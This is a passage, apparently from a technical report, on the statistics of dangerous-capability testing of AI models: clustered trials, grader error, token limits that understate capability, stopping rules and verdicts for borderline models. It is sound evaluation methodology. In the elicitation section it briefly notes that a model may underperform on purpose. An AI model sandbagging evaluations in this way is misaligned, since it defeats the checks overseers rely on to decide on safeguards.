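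variance of the average = σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(N·T)

Here σ_b, the between-task spread, is the standard deviation of the model's true success rates across tasks. The within-task variance, σ_w², measures how much results vary when the model repeats the same task. Extra runs shrink only the second term.

If the spread is 30 points, the standard error for 40 tasks can't fall below 30/√40, or about 4.7 points. To keep false clearances to 5%, evaluators have to set the cutoff 1.645 standard errors below the threshold, at about 12.2%. A model with a gap of less than about 8 points will then probably fail, however often evaluators run each task. The table shows how little the repeats help, and its last column gives the gap at which a model has an even chance of clearance.

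| Runs of each task | Total trials | Standard error | Equivalent number of independent trials | Smallest resolvable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6.3 points | 40 | 10.4 points |
| 2 | 80 | 5.6 points | 51 | 9.2 points |
| 10 | 400 | 4.9 points | 66 | 8.1 points |
| 100 | 4,000 | 4.8 points | 71 | 7.8 points |
| No limit | No limit | 4.7 points | 71 | 7.8 points |

Evaluators who treat 4,000 such trials as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.6 points and set the cutoff at 19%. A model that averages exactly 20% over the whole family would then have about a 41% chance of passing, instead of 5%. Sequential and betting tests have the same problem if they reuse 40 tasks, because their guarantee then covers only the average over those tasks. Likewise, 14 failures on one simulated network rule out a 20% success rate only for that network.

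A spread of 30 points is realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that success rates on individual questions roughly follow a U-shaped curve, with many questions that a model almost always or almost never answers correctly. For a model that averages 20%, the curve implies a spread of about 28 points. Mustahsan and colleagues measured about 32 points for GPT-4o with web search on 53 questions from GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. Even with 64 runs of each question, or 3,392 in total, the 95% confidence interval for the model's 22.7% success rate runs from 14.0% to 31.4%. A formula elsewhere in the paper treats all runs as independent and would give only ±1.4 points.

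### Counting clustered trials

Survey statisticians have long had a correction for observations that come in groups. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models and credits it to Leslie Kish's work from 1965. If evaluators run each task B times, the variance is larger than it would be with independent trials by a factor called the design effect:

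design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks, σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²). In the example it is 0.56, so ten runs of each task give a design effect of 6.1, and 400 trials give only as much information as 400/6.1, or about 66, independent trials. However many times a task is run, it can't give more information than 1/ρ independent trials.

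Published values of ρ vary widely. *EVA-Bench* (2026) measured how consistently voice agents complete tasks in 213 scenarios. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of whom language models mention by name, collected 2,400 answers to 120 prompts. The design effect was 5.9, so the answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones.

| Test | Share of variance between tasks (ρ) | Most that one task can be worth |
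|---|---|---|
| GAIA, easiest level, GPT-5 | 0.77 | 1.3 trials |
| GAIA, easiest level, GPT-4o | 0.56 | 1.8 trials |
| GAIA, hardest level, GPT-4o | 0.30 | 3.3 trials |
| Voice agents completing tasks | 0.27 to 0.31 | 3.2 to 3.7 trials |
| Names in model answers | 0.26 | 3.9 trials |

Tasks can also form clusters. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the example of reading tests with several questions about each passage, and recommends standard errors that account for these groups. If the 40 networks were variations on eight basic designs, with five networks each and a correlation of 0.3 within a design, they would give about as much information as 18 unrelated networks. The standard error could not fall below about 7 points.

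Evaluators can estimate the between-task spread by running every task only twice. Half the share of tasks that switch between success and failure estimates σ_w². Subtracting it from p(1−p), where p is the average success rate, gives σ_b². In the example, about 14% of tasks would switch. *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests coding agents on web development, found that 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between two runs of the same model, even at temperature 0, which should in theory make a model's output repeatable.

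With only a few runs of each task, the spread of the task averages overstates the true between-task spread because it includes run-to-run noise. Wang gives a correction for this. Having few tasks causes the opposite problem, making standard errors too small. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a rule of thumb that standard errors for clustered data tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 clusters (here, each task is a cluster). With 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate have a rate of 8 to 12%.

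Comparing whole runs of a benchmark also misses the error that comes from the choice of tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each configuration ran through the benchmark ten times, and the gap between its best and worst scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. In one configuration, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs. Those runs all used the same 500 tasks. With a fresh draw of 500 tasks for each run, the standard deviation would be about 2.1 points.

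### New tasks or a fixed set

For the same number of trials, adding new tasks reduces the standard error more than repeating old ones. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that with a typical ratio of the two variances, four runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs on each of ten tasks. If every trial uses a newly drawn task, the trial counts in the earlier sections need no correction. Evaluating a model at 19% then requires almost 10,000 different tasks. Repeating each task without limit would reduce the number of tasks only to about 5,500.

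Alternatively, a policy can define its threshold as the average on one fixed set of tasks. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the agency's guidance on statistical models for AI evaluation, calls this "benchmark accuracy" and distinguishes it from "generalized accuracy", the average over all similar questions. The choice can change the conclusion, because two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In the example, resolving a one-point gap in benchmark accuracy would take about 4,300 trials, or 108 runs of each of the 40 tasks. The result would apply only to the 40 networks in those tasks, and attackers will choose other networks.

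Wang is more optimistic about comparisons between two models. Models of similar ability tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the between-task variation cancels when both answer the same questions. When one model is compared with a threshold of 20%, there is no second set of results to subtract, so the variation remains in full.

### Grading errors

Suppose a grader wrongly marks 2% of failures as successes and misses 5% of successes. If the true success rate is p, the observed rate approaches

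0.02·(1 − p) + 0.95·p = 0.02 + 0.93·p

A model with a true rate of 19% therefore has a measured rate of 19.7%. If evaluators still compare the measured rate with 20%, the gap is a third of a point instead of one point, and the number of trials needed rises about ninefold, from nearly 10,000 to about 90,000. Models with true rates between about 19.4% and 20% have measured rates above the threshold, so extra trials only make a false alarm more likely.

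Errors that lower the measured success rate are more dangerous than errors that raise it. If the grader marks 1% of failures as successes but misses 10% of successes, a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% will have a measured rate of 18.8% on average. In the test designed for a one-point gap, with about 9,770 trials and a cutoff of 19.3%, the model would pass about 91% of the time.

Evaluators can correct the threshold instead of the results. With the first grader, a model with a true success rate of 20% scores 20.6%, and using 20.6% as the threshold reduces the number of trials needed to about 11,600. This correction requires knowing the grader's error rates. Suppose experts check 500 of the model's failures and 100 of its successes by hand and find the error rates above. Uncertainty about those rates still leaves a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points in the model's success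 rate. Evaluators then cannot resolve gaps of less than about 1.2 points between the model's success rate and the threshold until the experts check more verdicts.

Asking an AI grader the same question again doesn't replace these checks. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings of each item from the same model. On one benchmark, the ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because a model that misjudges an item once usually does so again.

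### Weak elicitation

Suppose a model would succeed 25% of the time in the hands of a capable attacker, but only 15% of the time in the evaluators' set-up. The model is above the 20% threshold, but running more trials makes it more likely to pass, because they measure the 15% rate more precisely. Its chance of passing is about 28% with 83 trials, 80% with 368, and over 99% with 1,000.

A common cause of these errors is a limit on the number of tokens the model may use. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI examined this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. They gave six models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and ran each task five times under each of two conditions. The model was told whether its submitted answer was correct in one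 condition, and only that the answer had been saved in the other. In both, it could try again and could summarise earlier work to make room for more. The study also used existing results from two cybersecurity tests, with limits of 50 and 100 million tokens.

The table gives the average gain from raising the usual published limit to the study's limit. Where published limits vary, it uses the highest.

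| Benchmark | Usual limit | Study's limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

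The gains in software were small partly because the usual token limits were already high. On the 71 cybersecurity challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models generally gained more than older ones, by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. An evaluation that keeps its old token limit can therefore understate the capabilities of each new generation by more than the last as models approach the threshold.

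These effects are larger than most gaps that evaluators would try to resolve with extra trials. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that about 8% of the institute's tasks could be solved only with more than 10 million tokens. It describes a hypothetical model whose success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, which would take it across the threshold in the worked example. AISI's later article, *More compute, more capability*, reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. With a lower limit, evaluators could have collected thousands of failures and concluded that no model could carry out the attack.

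Other test settings also affect the score. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1, where its output is more varied, and 20.4% at temperature 0. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether its answers were correct, and 9 points when it wasn't. Someone breaking into a network usually finds out whether an attempt has worked, so a test without that feedback may understate the threat.

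To detect a token limit that is too low, evaluators can plot the success rate against the number of tokens used and check whether the curve is still rising at the end. McFadyen and colleagues consider the remaining growth weak if, over the last doubling, it is less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose a model succeeds 13% of the time within 25 million tokens and 15% within 50 million. AISI finds that each doubling adds roughly the same amount on its cybersecurity tasks, so this model would reach about 17% at 100 million tokens and almost 22% at 500 million. The policy has to state how many tokens an attacker might use, because the model can be below the threshold at one limit and above it at another.

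Longer runs leave less money for repeats. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, so $10,000 pays for 1,000 runs. Cutting the limit to 5 million tokens might pay for ten times as many, but the extra runs would only give a more precise estimate of what the model can do with too few tokens.

Evaluators can also read the logs of failed runs. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a LessWrong post on AISI's methods, points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would help the model solve more tasks. If a run ended because a tool crashed, evaluators need a better tool rather than another trial. A model may also underperform on purpose, and more trials of the same kind would not correct for that.

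Better elicitation can even replace trials. Kaur compares test procedures by how well they separate safe models from unsafe ones. If an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. Ordinary test prompts would need about 4,400 harmless answers to provide the same evidence when the two possible harm rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence, even if its success rate is high.

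### Test tasks and real harm

Even a perfect measurement gives only the success rate on the test tasks. Kaur argues that a safety evaluation also needs inputs that represent real use and results that carry over to inputs outside the test, and running more trials provides neither. For instance, AISI notes that The Last Ones and Cooling Tower simulate small, undefended networks to which the model already has access. Success on them is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do against a company with an active security team.

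*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows when a limited number of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. An average success rate is easy to certify because random samples from the family are enough, however the model works internally. To certify the average in each of several settings that have nothing in common, evaluators need separate trials for each. For example, testing on five unrelated kinds of network takes about five times as many trials as testing on one.

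When the settings overlap, evaluators can draw tasks from a shared pool and reweight the results for each setting. The number of trials they need then depends mainly on how well the pool covers every setting. Every kind of task that occurs in a setting must have some chance of being drawn. If the pool contains no attacks through stolen passwords, evaluators cannot measure how good the model is at them, however many trials they run.

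Claims about every possible input are much harder to support. Wu and colleagues prove that testing a model only through its answers can't, in general, show that it never fails. If a model can receive about a trillion inputs (2⁴⁰) and misbehaves on a randomly placed block of about 275,000 of them, it has at least a 75% chance of passing every test when evaluators try a million inputs. So evaluators can hope to show that a model succeeds less than 20% of the time on a defined family of attacks, but not that no prompt will make it help an attacker.

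The proof allows for models whose behaviour on tested inputs reveals little about their behaviour on untested ones. Evaluators who know how the two are related can sometimes do better. But Wu and colleagues also assume that evaluators know every task that matters, and deciding which tasks matter may be the hardest part of a real risk assessment.

*NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment by Princeton researchers on draft NIST guidance, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. It points to a growing number of field reports that describe a gap between AI agents' benchmark scores and their results in real use. Evaluators can look for such a gap by running a small number of more realistic tests on models with known proxy scores. Suppose two models both score 10% on the proxy, but one succeeds in 5% of attacks on a realistic, defended network and the other in 25%. Any rule that converts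 proxy scores into real success rates must then be off by at least ten percentage points for one of them.

### Estimating the smallest resolvable gap

A small pilot can show whether more trials are worth buying. For the worked example, it could go as follows:

1. Decide what the threshold refers to: a fixed set of tasks or a wider family, and how many tokens an attacker might use.
2. Run every task twice and calculate the between-task spread from the share of results that switch. A spread of 30 points over 40 tasks leaves a standard error of 4.7 points. If the threshold refers to a fixed set, this error is zero.
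3. Check a sample of successes and failures by hand, correct the threshold for the grader's errors, and calculate the uncertainty that remains. In the example above, it is 0.7 points.
4. Compare the success rates at half the token limit and at the full limit. If the last doubling added two points and an attacker might use twice the limit, allow two points for weak elicitation.
5. Combine the results:

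smallest resolvable gap = z_α·√(task error² + grading error²) + elicitation shortfall

The formula squares the task and grading errors before adding them because they are independent and may partly cancel. It adds the elicitation shortfall in full because a low token limit always pushes the result in the same direction. The total here is 1.645 × √(4.7² + 0.7²) + 2, or about 10 points. The formula has no term for the mismatch between the test and real harm, so evaluators have to state their assumption about it alongside the result.

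Repeating the same tasks cannot reveal a gap of less than 10 points. With one run of each of the 40 tasks, the smallest detectable gap is about 12.5 points, and unlimited repeats reduce it only to 10. Adding 160 new tasks and running each of the 200 once would reduce it to about 7 points.

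## When to stop testing a borderline model, and what verdict to record

More testing may not be worthwhile even when it could show which side of the threshold a model is on. Nearly 10,000 trials would probably be enough to show that a model with a true success rate of 19% is below the 20% threshold, but the developer might lose less by adding the safeguards. Whether to keep testing depends on the cost of each trial and the consequences of a wrong verdict.

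### The price of settling a close case

Suppose a trial costs $100. In the worked example, settling a gap of g, written as a fraction, takes about 1/g² trials and so costs about $100/g². Suppose also that a wrong verdict costs $10 million times the gap, which is $1 million at ten points and $100,000 at one point. Alternatively, suppose every wrong verdict costs $10 million, however small the gap.

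| Gap | Cost of the trials | Loss if proportional to the gap | Loss if fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | $8,300 | $1 million | $10 million |
| 5 points | $37,000 | $500,000 | $10 million |
| 2 points | $241,000 | $200,000 | $10 million |
| 1 point | $977,000 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| 0.3 points | $11 million | $30,000 | $10 million |

If the loss is proportional to the gap, testing stops paying when c/g² = L·g, where c is the cost per trial and L the loss per unit of gap. Solving for g gives

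g = (c/L)^(1/3)

With these figures, the limit is about 2.15 points, where the trials and the error each cost about $215,000. If the loss is a fixed sum L, the limit is √(c/L), or about 0.3 points, and evaluators could justify spending up to $10 million.

Nobody knows the loss from a wrong verdict precisely, but the cube root reduces the effect of errors in the estimate. Overestimating the loss L by a factor of eight only halves the limit. Both limits favor more testing, because they assume that the verdict would certainly be wrong without the trials. If it had an even chance of being right anyway, the limits would rise to about 2.7 and 0.45 points.

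### Which loss fits which threshold

A proportional loss suits a threshold set at the point where the harm safeguards prevent begins to outweigh the burden they impose. If a model at 19% gets safeguards by mistake, they impose their full burden but prevent almost as much harm. If a model at 21% goes without them, the resulting harm only slightly outweighs the burden avoided.

A threshold chosen by convention, such as a round 20%, may be far from the point where safeguards become worthwhile. If they are already worthwhile at 10%, correctly clearing a model at 19% does considerable harm, as does mistakenly clearing one at 21%. More trials can't fix this, so the policy needs a lower threshold.

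Assigning the same loss to a wrong verdict, however close the model is to the threshold, makes sense if danger really jumps there. Suppose a successful attack earns criminals five times what an attempt costs them. They make money only with a model that succeeds more than 20% of the time, so the number of attacks could rise sharply at 20%. Paying to detect a difference of a third of a percentage point makes sense only if evaluators know where the jump is about that precisely, which they rarely will.

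A false alarm costs the developer roughly a fixed sum, since safeguards cost about the same for a model at 19% as for one at 10%, while most of the benefit of those safeguards goes to other people. A developer may therefore want to continue testing long after the public has stopped gaining from it. When the public has more to gain from approval than the developer does, the developer may instead stop too early. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) examines drug companies that give up on promising products because trials are expensive, and proposes that the regulator refund part of the trial cost if it approves the product. In simulations based on antibiotic development, this protocol raised the benefit to society by more than 35% compared with standard, non-sequential protocols.

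### A long test is evidence of a small gap

Evaluators don't know the gap when they start, so they have to judge during the test whether to continue. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) studies this choice when both observations and wrong decisions add to the loss. In 1961, the statistician Herman Chernoff posed a version with a loss that closely resembles the proportional loss above. In his problem, as described in *Numerical Methods For Bayes Sequential Decision Problems* (Chernoff and Petkau, 1984), a tester has to decide whether an unknown average is above or below zero. Each observation adds the same amount to the loss, and a wrong decision adds more the further the average is from zero.

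Under the best rule, evaluators need strong evidence to stop early and less to stop later. The table gives approximate values for the worked example with a proportional loss, assuming all gaps seemed equally plausible before testing. Evaluators stop when the number of successes is far enough above or below 20% of the trials, and record the verdict for that side.

| Trials so far | Stop if successes differ from 20% of trials by about | In standard errors |
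|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 7 | 1.2 |
| 400 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 800 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 1,600 | 2 | 0.15 |

After 100 trials, a result close to 20% is weak evidence of how far the model's true rate is from the threshold, but after 800 it suggests that the gap is small. A wrong verdict would then do little harm, and preventing it with more trials would take a long time.

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, show how much the decision to stop depends on what the tester believes at the start. They model a person who compares two options and is worse off the longer she takes. If she knows how much better one option is, but not which one, she treats a long run of even results as noise, and her standard for stopping stays the same, as in the sequential probability ratio test. If she doesn't know the size of the difference, she takes the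 same results as a sign that the options are nearly equal, and stops. In this case, the difference she requires before stopping falls towards zero over time, and her quick decisions are right more often than her slow ones, on average over the differences she expected.

A deadline also lowers the standard of evidence for stopping, because it leaves less time to benefit from new information. Chernoff calculated the effect for a related game with a maximum length. The player should stop at a significance level of 0.02 after 1% of that length, 0.14 after 10% and 0.29 halfway through.

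The result also assumes that each trial costs the same. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that almost any stopping standard, even a rising one, can be optimal if the cost changes over time in the right way. A tester who plans for the worst case instead of relying on prior beliefs may not loosen the standard at all. Adusumilli (2022), in *How to sample and when to stop sampling*, derives such a rule for comparing two treatments. If we apply it to one model and a known threshold, with the same hypothetical costs, testing stops when the number of successes is about 6 above or below 20% of the number of trials, however long the test has run. A model exactly at the threshold takes about 210 trials on average, or $21,000. The hardest case for this rule is a model whose true success rate is 1.6 percentage points from the threshold, which it puts on the wrong side about 23% of the time. Adusumilli argues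 that insisting on a fixed error probability may be misplaced when the options barely differ.

A safety policy can't adopt either rule unchanged, since both would clear a model at exactly 20% about half the time. The developer in the worked example has promised to clear such a model at most 5% of the time, which makes sense only if false clearances matter even close to the threshold. Evaluators can still treat a long run of results near 20% as a reason to stop without clearing the model, while keeping the evidence required for clearance the same.

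A catastrophic error can still be large when the measured gap is small, which is partly a reason to test more. If the loss were a thousand times larger, at $10 billion per unit of gap, testing would be worth the money for gaps down to about 0.2 points, which would take about 215,000 trials. The measured gap may also be wrong because of weak elicitation, but that calls for better elicitation or a buffer rather than more trials.

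The objection is much weaker if the developer must add safeguards whenever the test ends without a verdict. Giving up then risks only a false alarm, and evaluators can weigh the consequences of one against the expense of more trials.

### Buffers and indifference zones

A buffer and an indifference zone can cover the same five points below the threshold and have opposite effects on how much testing is needed. With a buffer from 15% to 20%, the policy requires safeguards from 15% upwards. A model at 19% no longer needs thousands of trials, because it gets safeguards anyway. But a model at 14% is now one point below the line, and showing that it falls below takes about 7,700 trials. The buffer protects against weak elicitation and rapid progress, but it only shifts the need for many trials to models just below 15%.

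With an indifference zone from 15% to 20%, either verdict is acceptable for a model between those rates. A model at 20% must have at most a 5% chance of being cleared, and a model at 15% or below must have at least an 80% chance. A test of 368 trials meets both conditions, and no model requires more.

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses with Confidence Limits* (2010) credits the idea of an indifference zone to Wald, who reasoned that the choice between two verdicts hardly matters close to the threshold. This holds only if the zone is narrow enough. *Hypothesis testing for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2014) notes that a test of fixed length can't be used without such a zone, because whatever the number of trials, some gaps from the threshold are too small to detect.

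In software verification, engineers often centre the indifference zone on the required probability, as *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) describes. For a dangerous capability, the whole zone should lie below the threshold. A policy can also combine the zone with a buffer. With a buffer from 15% to 20% and an indifference zone from 10% to 15%, about 280 trials are enough. But most models between 15% and 20%, and many between 10% and 15%, will then get safeguards they don't strictly need.

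Measurement laboratories use a "guard band", which is like a buffer but applies to the measured value. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the international association for laboratory accreditation, defines it as the distance between the legal limit and the stricter limit a measurement must meet to pass. In the worked example, it is the distance between the 20% threshold and the cutoff for clearance. More trials shrink this distance but don't change a policy's buffer. In doping tests, the guard band lies above the limit, so that innocent athletes are unlikely to fail because of measurement error.

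### Caps and giving up early

A cap on the number of trials limits the amount of testing without requiring evaluators to name an indifference zone. Suppose they allow 400 trials, each on a newly drawn task, and clear the model if it succeeds at most 66 times. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% passes about 4% of the time, and one with a rate of 15% passes 82% of the time. Models with rates in between will often remain unresolved.

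Evaluators can stop before the cap once the remaining trials can't change the verdict. *How Many Posterior Samples?* (2026) calls this "exact curtailment" and points out that it always gives the same verdict as the full test. After the 67th success, the model can no longer be cleared. A model with a 25% success rate reaches that point after about 268 trials on average, a third fewer than the cap.

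Evaluators can save more trials by stopping once the model is very unlikely to pass, which clinical researchers call stopping for futility. If the model has succeeded 45 times in the first 200 trials, it can pass only if it succeeds at most 21 times in the next 200. Even a model with a true success rate of 15% would do this only about 4% of the time, so stopping here adds few false alarms.

Another option is to stop when extra trials barely improve precision. In simulations by Arviv and colleagues, such a rule cut the cost by 44% and widened the margin of error by only 0.132 points. However, the rule doesn't depend on the threshold, so testing may stop just before the verdict becomes clear or continue after it has.

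### Three verdicts and a default

A test with only two verdicts has to put every borderline model on one side of the threshold or the other. Adding a third verdict, "unresolved", makes it possible to limit both kinds of wrong verdict. *Error control for probabilistic model checking* presents a method that sometimes reports an undecided result, which lets it bound the probability of error even inside what would otherwise be an indifference zone.

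*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested AI models on Australian medical regulations, using a three-outcome rule written before any model was run. The rule compares the 95% confidence interval for the leading model's score with a threshold. If the whole interval is on one side, the question is settled. Otherwise, the rule calls for more test items. GPT-6 Astra Pro answered 92.7% of 137 questions correctly, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%.

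The original threshold was 90%, but Epstein raised it to 95% after seeing earlier results, arguing that one error in ten is too many for such rules. The model's result is unresolved at either threshold. If its score stayed the same, about 470 questions would be enough to show that it exceeds 90%, and about 350 to show that it falls short of 95%, so the change would determine whether the model eventually passes. Epstein reports the change openly, but a developer with a product to release shouldn't be able to change the threshold after seeing results. The rule also doesn't limit the number of questions, so a model close enough to the threshold could require new ones indefinitely.

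For a dangerous capability, the procedure could go as follows:

1. Before the first trial, write down the threshold, the error limits and what happens if the result is unresolved.
2. Estimate the smallest resolvable gap from a pilot, and the gap below which trials stop paying. Plan for a gap no smaller than the larger of the two.
3. Calculate the number of trials for that gap and make it the cap.
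4. Run the trials, and stop early only under rules written down beforehand.
5. Record "below" or "above" if the evidence meets the standard for that verdict. Otherwise, record "unresolved" and apply the default.

With the cap of 400 trials, evaluators could record "below" for 66 or fewer successes, "above" for 94 or more, and "unresolved" in between. The table shows how often each verdict would occur if they ran all 400.

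| True success rate | Below | Unresolved | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 15% | 82% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| 19% | 11% | 87% | 1% |
| 20% | 4% | 91% | 5% |
| 21% | 1% | 86% | 12% |
| 25% | under 0.1% | 23% | 77% |

ILAC also describes a scheme with four verdicts, which splits the middle range at the limit into "conditional pass" and "conditional fail". Here, 80 or fewer successes would count as at least a conditional pass. A model with a true rate of 21% would score that low about a third of the time, so a conditional pass would be a poor reason to release a model without safeguards.

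When testing ends without a conclusive result, the default verdict has to come from the safety policy, because the statistics don't supply one. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements*, a standard for this kind of testing, explicitly gives no rules for acting on an inconclusive result. In the protocol by Artola Velasco and colleagues, a product that hasn't produced enough evidence by the final step is not approved. The equivalent for a dangerous capability is to require safeguards, which also removes the incentive for weak testing.

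A verdict of "unresolved" can lead to further evaluation. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of efficient evaluation methods, notes that a staged test may also escalate a case. Evaluators could pass an unresolved model to human experts or run a more realistic test. If the developer wants more trials of the same kind, evaluators must include the earlier results and either use a test with an anytime-valid guarantee or correct for the extra chance to pass.

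The test report should state the number of trials and successes, the confidence interval, the smallest resolvable gap and the stopping rule. Readers need the stopping rule because classical tests keep their error guarantees only if researchers follow the stated protocol exactly (Adusumilli, 2024, *Optimal Tests Following Sequential Experiments*). Anytime-valid tests remove this condition but are less likely to detect a real difference. ILAC also expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the decision rule before the measurement, and expects the laboratory to name that rule in its report.

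For a model that succeeded 74 times in 400 trials, the entry might read:

- **Result:** 18.5% success, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.0% to 22.6%.
- **Smallest resolvable gap:** about 5 points with this number of trials, if errors in grading and elicitation are negligible.
- **Stopping rule:** a cap of 400 trials, with no early stopping.
- **Verdict:** unresolved, so the safeguards apply.

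## Dividing a budget among capabilities, checkpoints and models

Developers test a new model for several dangerous capabilities, often at several points during its training, and all these tests share one budget. If they divide it equally, they waste many trials on capabilities whose result was clear after a few dozen.

### Several capabilities at once

Suppose a model is below a 20% threshold on four capabilities, with gaps of 15, 10, 5 and 2 points. Each capability needs a number of trials roughly proportional to 1/gap², so the difficulty of the whole problem is

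H = Σ 1/gap²

| Gap | 1/gap² | Share of H | Share of 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 44 | 1.5% | 44 |
| 10 points | 100 | 3.3% | 99 |
| 5 points | 400 | 13.1% | 394 |
| 2 points | 2,500 | 82.1% | 2,463 |

If evaluators divide 3,000 trials this way and check whether each observed rate is below 20%, they have about a 1.2% chance of at least one wrong verdict. If they instead give each capability 750 trials, the chance is about 8.6%, almost all of it from the capability with the 2-point gap. An equal split would need about 7,500 trials in total to bring the chance down to 1.2%.

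Statisticians call this a thresholding bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Each "arm" pays out at an unknown rate, and the player has to work out which arms pay more than a set amount. Here, the arms are the capabilities. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, give a method for players who don't know the gaps in advance:

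1. Run one trial for each capability.
2. For each capability, take the distance between the observed success rate and the threshold, and add a small number ε, the precision parameter.
3. Multiply the result by the square root of the number of trials run on that capability so far.
4. Run the next trial on the capability with the smallest product.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out. Then classify each capability by the side of the threshold on which its observed rate lies.

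Suppose ε is zero and two capabilities have observed rates of 10% and 18% after 100 trials each. The products are 1.0 and 0.2, so the next trial goes to the second capability. If the observed rates stayed the same, it would get every trial until it had 2,500 in total.

For trials that end in success or failure, Locatelli and colleagues prove that the chance of any wrong verdict is at most

exp(−T/(16H) + 2·ln((ln T + 1)·K))

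where T is the total number of trials and K the number of capabilities. In the example, this limit falls to 5% only at about 540,000 trials, so it is far too loose for planning. Its value lies in showing that the error shrinks exponentially with T/H. A matching lower bound proves that no method can do better than this in general, apart from constants and a slowly growing term. In simulations with ten arms and 500 trials, only methods that knew H in advance did better. An equal split is best when all the gaps are the same.

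The precision parameter, ε, keeps one case very close to the threshold from using up the budget. Mistakes about capabilities within ε of the threshold don't count as errors, and ε is added to every gap in H. With ε at 2 points, H falls from 3,044 to 933, and the hardest capability's share falls from 82% to 67%. This margin extends to both sides of the threshold. For a dangerous capability, evaluators can move the margin below 20% by giving the algorithm a threshold of 17.5% and an ε of 2.5 points.

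The best ε depends on the budget and on the unknown gaps, as Tao, Blanco and colleagues (2019) point out in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret*. If ε is too large, the algorithm neglects close cases that an ample budget could resolve. Their algorithm replaces ε with a term that lowers a capability's priority as it receives more trials. It aims for the fewest wrong verdicts on average, so it can give up on a capability too close to the threshold to resolve and classify the others correctly. They also prove that splitting the trials equally can require on the order of K times as many trials as the best method.

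Both algorithms would clear a model at exactly 20% about half the time. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (2019) notes that work on this problem penalises both kinds of error equally and assumes that no arm is exactly at the threshold. A developer who has promised a 5% limit on false clearances can still use either algorithm to choose which capability to test next, but should use a separate betting test to reach the verdict on each capability. Those tests remain valid when evaluators choose the next trial based on earlier results.

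*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. Its method estimates the number of tasks on which a model's success rate exceeds a set level, and gives each new run to the task expected to reduce the uncertainty about that number the most. On two tests of AI agents, this took 43 to 44% fewer runs than an equal split. It saved no runs on a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests. The level there was 95% and the model refused most prompts more often than that, so almost every prompt had a refusal rate close to the level. With the level at 80% or lower, the method saved 54 to 84% of the runs.

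Evaluators can save many more trials if the same safeguards apply as soon as any one capability reaches the threshold. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, study the mirror image of this problem, whether the lowest of several averages is below a threshold. They show that the best way to sample depends on the answer. Here, if one capability is above the threshold, evaluators should concentrate on it. If its success rate is 40%, about 30 trials can be enough to show that it is above, and the others need no further testing. If all the capabilities are below the threshold, evaluators have to show this for each one.

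### Trials of unequal price

A multiple-choice question costs a fraction of a cent and an attack on a simulated network can cost more than $100. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Aware Optimal Pairwise Pure Exploration*, prove a lower bound on the total cost of such a problem, in which the evidence from each trial is divided by its price. For capabilities with fixed thresholds, the bound is proportional to the sum of price/KL, or roughly

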